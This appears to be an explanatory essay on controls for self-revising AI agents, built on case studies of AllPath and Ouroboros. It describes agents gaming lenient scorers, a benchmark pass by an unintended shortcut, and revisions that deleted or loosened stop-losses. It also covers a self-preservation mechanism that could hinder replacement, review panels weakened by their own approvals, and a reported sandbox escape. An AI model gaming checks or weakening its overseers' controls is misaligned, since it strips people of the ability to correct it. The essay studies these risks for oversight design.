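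In 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise, under which its staff would need either a subpoena or a special request approved by the commissioners to see the code. The dispute continued, and in 2020 the CFTC withdrew the whole proposal. It instead adopted principles that require futures exchanges to have rules for preventing, detecting and limiting disruptions from electronic trading. The duty to control the programs moved to the exchanges, and CFTC staff still needed a subpoena to see the code.

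Both sides had reasonable arguments, and the compromise looks reasonable for a trading algorithm that stays the same for months. For an optimizer, preserving old versions matters more than quick access, because the faulty code may have disappeared thirty versions before the one an investigator obtains. The developer should have to keep a complete snapshot of every version, but could hold the snapshots itself until a regulator showed cause to see them. An independent custodian could store a digital fingerprint of each version as it is created. The fingerprint would reveal nothing useful about the code, but it would show whether the developer had later altered the snapshot.

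### The case for learning from the AI Act

Alessio Azzutti, a lecturer in law and technology at the University of Glasgow, thinks that trading regulators can also learn from AI regulation. *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading* (Azzutti, 2024) compared the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems with those for algorithmic trading under MiFID II, the directive that RTS 6 supplements. The AI Act was more detailed in all five areas: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency and human oversight.

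Azzutti criticizes the trading rules for treating every technology alike. A simple program that splits orders faces much the same rules as one that learns its own strategy. The rules also judge firms largely by how their programs behave in the market, often after the event. Firms assess their own compliance, and supervisors play no significant part in testing the systems. Firms also lack standard documentation of how they designed and trained a system, which makes it harder for outsiders to ask good questions. In *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology*, Azzutti suggests ranking trading systems by their methods, their capabilities and how much depends on them, and applying stricter rules to the riskier ones.

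The AI Act does not do this for trading, because algorithmic trading is not on its high-risk list. ESMA notes that the list is subject to annual review, so algorithmic trading could be added.

Azzutti's criticism of self-assessment is persuasive, and Knight and Citigroup both show how much a firm can overlook in its own controls. But the comparison is between legal texts, and more detailed requirements don't necessarily prevent more accidents. The trading rules have been tested by real failures, while the AI Act's high-risk requirements have yet to take effect. The Act would improve the records an outsider could inspect, but for most of the high-risk uses it lists, it lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself.

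## Two deployed systems that revise themselves

Much of the evidence on these controls comes from simulations or from systems that used only one or two of them. Two systems described in 2026 combined several controls and ran in real use for weeks or months. AllPath, a trading agent, rewrites its own trading rules, and Ouroboros, a coding agent, rewrites its own core code.

### How AllPath works

*AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a language-model agent that has traded since August 2026 on a paper account, which follows live market prices but holds no real money. Zhang is the operator, the only person who supervises the agent. A second account, the shadow account, mirrors the operator's real holdings and never sends an order.

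Each trading strategy is a text file. Its thesis gives the reason for holding a share, and its rules set conditions for trading, such as selling everything if the price falls below $170. An authorization setting determines whether a triggered rule sends the operator a notification, requires the operator's approval to trade or trades automatically. A status setting determines whether the strategy is live. During market hours, ordinary code with no language model checks the rules of every live strategy at least once an hour.

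Every order then passes through a gate that caps its value and the number of trades per day. The gate also limits how much the agent can spend on options (contracts that give the right to buy or sell at a set price) and its total exposure to them. The value caps never block an order to close an option position, because a limit that trapped the account in a losing trade would be dangerous. Only the operator can change the caps.

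After the market closes, the agent reviews its day using tools that can read but not trade, and it may propose revisions to its strategies. Code applies a revision only if it passes three integrity checks:

1. The current file is identical, byte for byte, to the one the agent worked from.
2. The new version number is higher than the old one.
3. Only the thesis and the rules have changed.

If a check fails, the strategy does not change and the proposal goes back to the queue. The first check was added because reviewers found a serious fault before release. Approving an old proposal could have silently undone a newer one that had tightened a stop-loss. The third check prevents the agent from giving itself permission to trade without approval or taking a strategy out of monitoring.

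AllPath can apply revisions automatically or hold them for the operator's approval. In automatic mode, if the account's value falls too far below its peak, a drawdown breaker holds new revisions for approval. Trading continues, and only the operator can restore automatic approval. For an optimizer that doesn't trade, a developer could use a fall in a fixed safety score as the trigger.

### Freezing a program's authority over itself

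Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, make the general case for settings like AllPath's authorization. They would let an evolving agent earn more authority through good performance, but only up to a ceiling that no performance can raise. If *B* is the set of effects the user allowed at the outset, and *P* is the set that the system proposes to allow now, the agent's active authority is

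*P* ∩ *B*

or whatever appears in both sets. Suppose a user allows a coding agent to edit files and run tests, but at first activates only the editing. A good record could earn the agent permission to run tests. It could never earn permission to release software to customers, because that is not in *B*, and only the user can issue a new *B*.

The argument for a fixed ceiling is that an agent often produces the evidence of its own good performance. An agent that writes the tests it passes, for example, would partly control its own promotion. Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent's effects stay within the ceiling if every protected action passes through a monitor that the agent can't alter and that never underestimates what an action will do.

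The second condition is hard to meet when a program can change its tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that installs a software package and can then do anything the package can do, under the same permission as before. Copying causes a different problem. According to *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), budgets and authority multiply when each successor gets a fresh copy of its parent's grant. If a version with a $100 budget produced five successors that each inherited that budget, together they could spend $500 even though nobody had raised a limit. The developer therefore has to freeze the total for a whole family of versions.

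AllPath's freeze also has a gap. A revision may change any rule, including the rules that limit losses, so it could delete a stop-loss and pass all three checks while the strategy's status remained live. The agent removed 11 rules during the automatic period. It also moved nine stop levels, five of them further from the market price, which allows a larger loss before the stop takes effect. A stricter version could let the agent tighten a stop by itself but require a person's approval to loosen or delete one. Zhang and Zhang apply the same asymmetry to authority, which an agent may always give up but needs evidence to gain.

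*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) restricts its agent more. The agent can rewrite its own prompts and tools but not the code that scores and approves the changes, and an unusually large gain has to wait for a person to review it. These limits seem wise, because the system's agents gamed lenient scorers four times while working on research problems.

### With and without human approval

Zhang and Li ran AllPath first with human approval and then with automatic approval. The table covers the revisions from the agent's nightly reviews.

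| | Human approval, 11–27 August | Automatic approval, 27 August–2 October |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 6 | 56 |
| Applied | 4 | 56 |
| Vetoed by the operator | 2 | Not applicable |
| Rejected by the code checks | 0 | 0 |
| Time from proposal to decision | Median 8.8 hours, range 11 minutes to 80.7 hours | About 2 minutes |

The first approved revision fixed a position limit that had never worked. The strategy's file expressed position sizes as fractions of the account, so 0.2 meant 20 per cent, but some rules allowed purchases if the position was "less than 12". The writer had meant 12 per cent, but a position can't exceed the whole account without borrowing, so the condition was always true. The agent noticed the mismatch and corrected the units.

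The two vetoed proposals had also passed every code check. The agent proposed buying near the current price after share prices had risen above the levels at which it was supposed to buy. The operator thought that chip shares moved in cycles and preferred to wait for a fall. No integrity check could have settled this disagreement about the market, and the vetoes don't show that the operator was right. The operator recorded the reason from memory about two weeks after the second veto.

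In the automatic period, 32 revisions applied to the paper account and 24 to the shadow account, where the operator still placed any trades by hand. The revisions added 19 rules. After a median of eight days, the operator removed 11 of them through a separate chat channel, where changes still needed human approval. Zhang and Li conclude that human oversight had moved later instead of disappearing.

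The 11 removals are weaker evidence than they appear to be. On 31 August the agent added the same kind of exit rule to four strategies, and on 8 September the operator removed all four. That single disagreement accounts for more than a third of the removals and for four of the eight-day delays. The operator may also have removed some rules while reorganizing a strategy, without thinking them wrong. But the count could also be too low, because rules that the agent added in late September had little time to be removed before the data ended.

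Removing a rule late may not undo all its effects. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave an agent a bolder description of itself, let it store memories under that description, and then restored the original. The agent's score for decisive, uncautious answers rose from 2.0 to 7.0 under the bolder description and fell only to 5.4 after the original was restored, so about two-thirds of the shift remained. The experiment was small, with five test tasks and one family of models. But AllPath's agent also keeps notes, including 141 "lessons" on the paper account. Deleting a rule doesn't delete what the agent concluded while the rule was in force.

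Comparing the two periods can't show which policy is safer, because they ran one after the other, in different markets, with the same operator, who helped write the paper. Two vetoes in six proposals are consistent with a true veto rate anywhere from 4 to 78 per cent. No real money was at stake, so the operator may have been more relaxed than a trader who could lose savings. The breaker never tripped, so nobody knows how well it would work. The code checks rejected nothing in either period, which suggests that the agent's proposals were well formed but is little evidence of how the checks would handle a program trying to get past them.

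### Failures that passed every check

Zhang and Li catalogued 20 faults and design lessons from building and running AllPath. Reviewers had caught 13 before the code went live, and six appeared in operation. In the most serious of these six, a monitoring failure, all four of the operator's live strategies had the status "draft" for several days. The code that watches prices therefore ignored them and their stop-losses were inactive, but every screen displayed them as normal.

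The freeze on status could not have prevented this, because it blocks changes to the setting without checking whether the setting is right. It also stopped the agent from activating the strategies itself. The operator found the problem by hand, and every screen now marks such strategies as "not monitored".

In another case, the broker's system reported success but returned no order number. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted although they did not exist, which used up five rules that could fire only once. The operator discovered this by reading the journal. Comparing the journal with the broker's records, as RTS 6 requires of trading firms, would probably have revealed it sooner. A third fault displayed the time an order was submitted as the time it was filled, a 17-hour error that misled the operator.

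None of these failures involved a bad revision. The integrity checks compared files with each other, but the faults were in how the files, the broker and the screens represented the real state of the account. A self-improving optimizer could fail the same way if its dashboard still listed a monitor as active after the monitor had stopped receiving data.

### Human approval of faster loops

A median wait of 8.8 hours is tolerable for an agent that revises its strategies once a night. If a loop proposed a revision every ten minutes, or six an hour, the number arriving during one such wait would be

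8.8 × 6 = 52.8

or about 53. The next table applies the same calculation to other loops and to AllPath's longest wait, which included a weekend.

| Time between proposals | Queued during the median wait | Queued during the longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| One day | Fewer than 1 | 3 |
| 4.2 hours, the Darwin Gödel Machine's average | 2 | 19 |
| 10 minutes | 53 | 484 |
| 1 minute | 528 | 4,842 |

The median comes from only six decisions by one person with other things to do, and a company could staff a review desk around the clock. But reviewers would still need time to read the proposals. A loop that makes a proposal every ten minutes produces 144 a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 24 hours, or three eight-hour shifts. One reviewer working eight hours would have 3 minutes and 20 seconds for each.

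AllPath's first integrity check would make the queue harder to clear. If all 53 proposals were edits to the same version of the same file, approving one would void the other 52. If each proposal instead built on the one before it, rejecting the first would make the other 52 depend on a rejected change. The loop could avoid both problems by waiting for each decision before proposing another revision, but at 8.8 hours per decision it would make fewer than three revisions a day.

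Reviewing changes after they take effect would remove the wait for review, but unwanted changes would stay in effect longer. AllPath's operator took a median of eight days to remove an unwanted rule, and AllPath typically applied about a dozen revisions in that time. A system that revised itself every ten minutes would apply 1,152 revisions in the same period.

Sending only the risky revisions to a person would shorten the review queue, but small changes can build up unnoticed. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a self-revising agent whose gate rejected any edit that made the agent fail a task it had previously solved. Five similar edits passed, and the sixth caused a 14 per cent drop in performance, although no edit had broken the rule. A reviewer who saw only the edits the gate flagged as risky might have seen none of the first five.

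*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that when decisions arrive much faster than people can verify them, approval becomes a formality. Evidence from software companies and projects partly supports this. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a software company that had set out to double its engineers' output with AI. Proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times. The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The company relied increasingly on automated review. Engineers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is somewhat reassuring, but He and colleagues warn that this measure can miss defects and code that is harder to maintain.

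Individual reviewers may also become less careful with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Approvals rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half, and comments per review fell by 22 per cent between the least and most experienced stages. The median wait grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but the longer waits did not mean closer reading. The agents' code may have improved over the same months, which would justify some of the extra trust. However, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

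Queues could make this worse. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer for whom each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. As the queue grows, each check delays more drafts, so the reviewer leaves more of them unchecked, even though busy periods often bring the riskiest ones.

A developer can measure whether human approval still works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject proposals, and planting faulty proposals that the system will block even if a reviewer approves them. If reviewers approve the planted faults, the program has more autonomy than the company's policy states. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum load for each reviewer, above which the company slows or pauses the agents or adds reviewers. A limit of five unreviewed proposals would pause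 a ten-minute loop within an hour. The loop would be much slower, but without a limit somebody would be approving changes they hadn't read.

A developer whose optimizer runs in a sandbox can avoid most of this queue by requiring human approval only for versions that will go into use. AllPath couldn't do this with its automatic revisions, because each took effect on an account that was already running.

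### Ouroboros and review by language models

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that can rewrite its tools, prompts and core code. The system replaces most human approval with review by language models. Its longest public deployment, an agent called Hope, ran for 161 days up to 6 August 2026 and dealt with about 3,600 people through channels such as web chat, email and Discord. People could report faults and suggest changes, but Hope decided which changes to pursue.

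Each change to the core code has to pass through a fixed sequence of steps. Ordinary code runs basic checks and takes a digital fingerprint of the proposed change. A panel of language models then reviews the change against a "constitution", a document of principles that the agent always has in its context. The change can't pass if too few of the models respond. Finally, the ordinary code takes a second fingerprint and abandons the change if the two differ, so the agent can't get one change approved and install another.

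The owner chooses how much of its own code the agent may edit. One mode blocks all such edits, another protects the files that govern the agent, and the most permissive allows edits to protected files if they pass review. The owner also decides whether an additional reviewer checks how a change affects the whole codebase.

The strongest controls lie outside the code that the agent rewrites. A separate supervisor program handles the operator's emergency stop before the agent receives the command, and ends every process the agent has started. The agent's ordinary tools can't raise its spending limit, and messages from the public can't directly make it change its code or restart. But the review logic is part of the codebase that the agent edits. The panel reviews changes to its own code, and if it approves one that weakens it, a weaker panel will review every later change.

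An agent that can choose its own models poses another risk. Razzhigaev and colleagues point out that switching models could make the agent more capable, or less inclined to refuse harmful requests, without any visible change to the task. They therefore treat the choice of model as a configuration change that must be audited. For a developer, it would also be a material change that calls for new tests.

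Hope made 1,085 changes to its own code, about one every three and a half hours, and the agent wrote 94.2 per cent of them. The deployment logged 1,522 reviewed attempts, and the panel's recent block rate was 63.5 per cent. If each change came from one attempt, that rate can't have applied throughout, because it would have left only about 556 changes. The panel may have become stricter, or the counts may cover different things. The panel rejected many proposals, but Razzhigaev and colleagues don't measure how many of those were harmful or how many harmful ones it approved. They acknowledge that the reviewing models can share blind spots with the agent.

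Ouroboros also set records on several benchmarks, including a score of 86.97 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line. An audit found that one trial had passed by using an unintended shortcut, and correcting for this lowered the score to 86.74 per cent. These runs used frozen versions with self-revision switched off, and Hope developed separately from them. The scores therefore show that the agent's design works well, but not that 161 days of rewriting its own code made Hope better or kept it safe.

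People noticed that Hope sometimes sent the same message twice, and Hope traced the fault and added a check for duplicates. In some benchmark runs, the agent inherited access to the operator's home folder and could put files on the real desktop. Once, almost all the uncommitted files in Hope's working copy were deleted, and a rescue mechanism already in the code activated before the operator reset the system. A mechanism that preserves the agent is useful for recovering lost work, but it could also hinder someone trying to replace the agent. Razzhigaev and colleagues take this as a reason for the supervisor to keep the power to halt the agent or roll it back.

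Hope's deeper reviews of its own code also kept failing, because the material had grown too large for the model reading it. Hope fixed this by ranking files by how many connections they had to the rest of the code and keeping the most connected ones. That is a sensible way to save space, but it could leave out rarely used code, such as the Power Peg code that Knight Capital had left in place for years. It also meant that the program being reviewed chose which parts the reviewer would see.

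### Where the two systems agree

AllPath and Ouroboros both check that the change taking effect is the one somebody reviewed, one by comparing files and the other by comparing fingerprints. Both keep their main limits on spending or trading where the agent's ordinary tools can't change them. In both systems, people found important faults that automatic review had missed when they read a journal or noticed a repeated message.

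The two systems differ most in what their automatic checks examine. AllPath's code checks whether a revision has the right form, and it rejected none of the 62 that the nightly reviews produced. The Ouroboros panel judges whether a change is a good idea, and it has recently blocked most proposed changes. A developer could use both kinds of check, since a language model might catch a harmful but well-formed edit, and arguments can't change the result of a simple file comparison.

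Neither deployment is strong evidence about more capable programs. Razzhigaev and colleagues recorded no case in which Hope resisted being shut down, but they don't report how often anyone tried to shut it down while it was working. AllPath's nightly agent could only propose edits to strategy files, so it had no direct way to attack the gate. A program that could find unknown security flaws, as OpenAI's models did when they escaped their sandbox, might gain access to a supervisor like the one Hope left alone. Better proposals could also be harder to judge. The operator was able to veto two of AllPath's proposals because they were simple enough to disagree with, but a reviewer may be unable to form an opinion about an edit that takes a week to understand.

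Both systems are open source, so other researchers could test them against stronger models. They could ask a model to write an AllPath revision that disables a stop-loss but passes every check, or a series of Ouroboros changes that each look harmless but together weaken the review panel.
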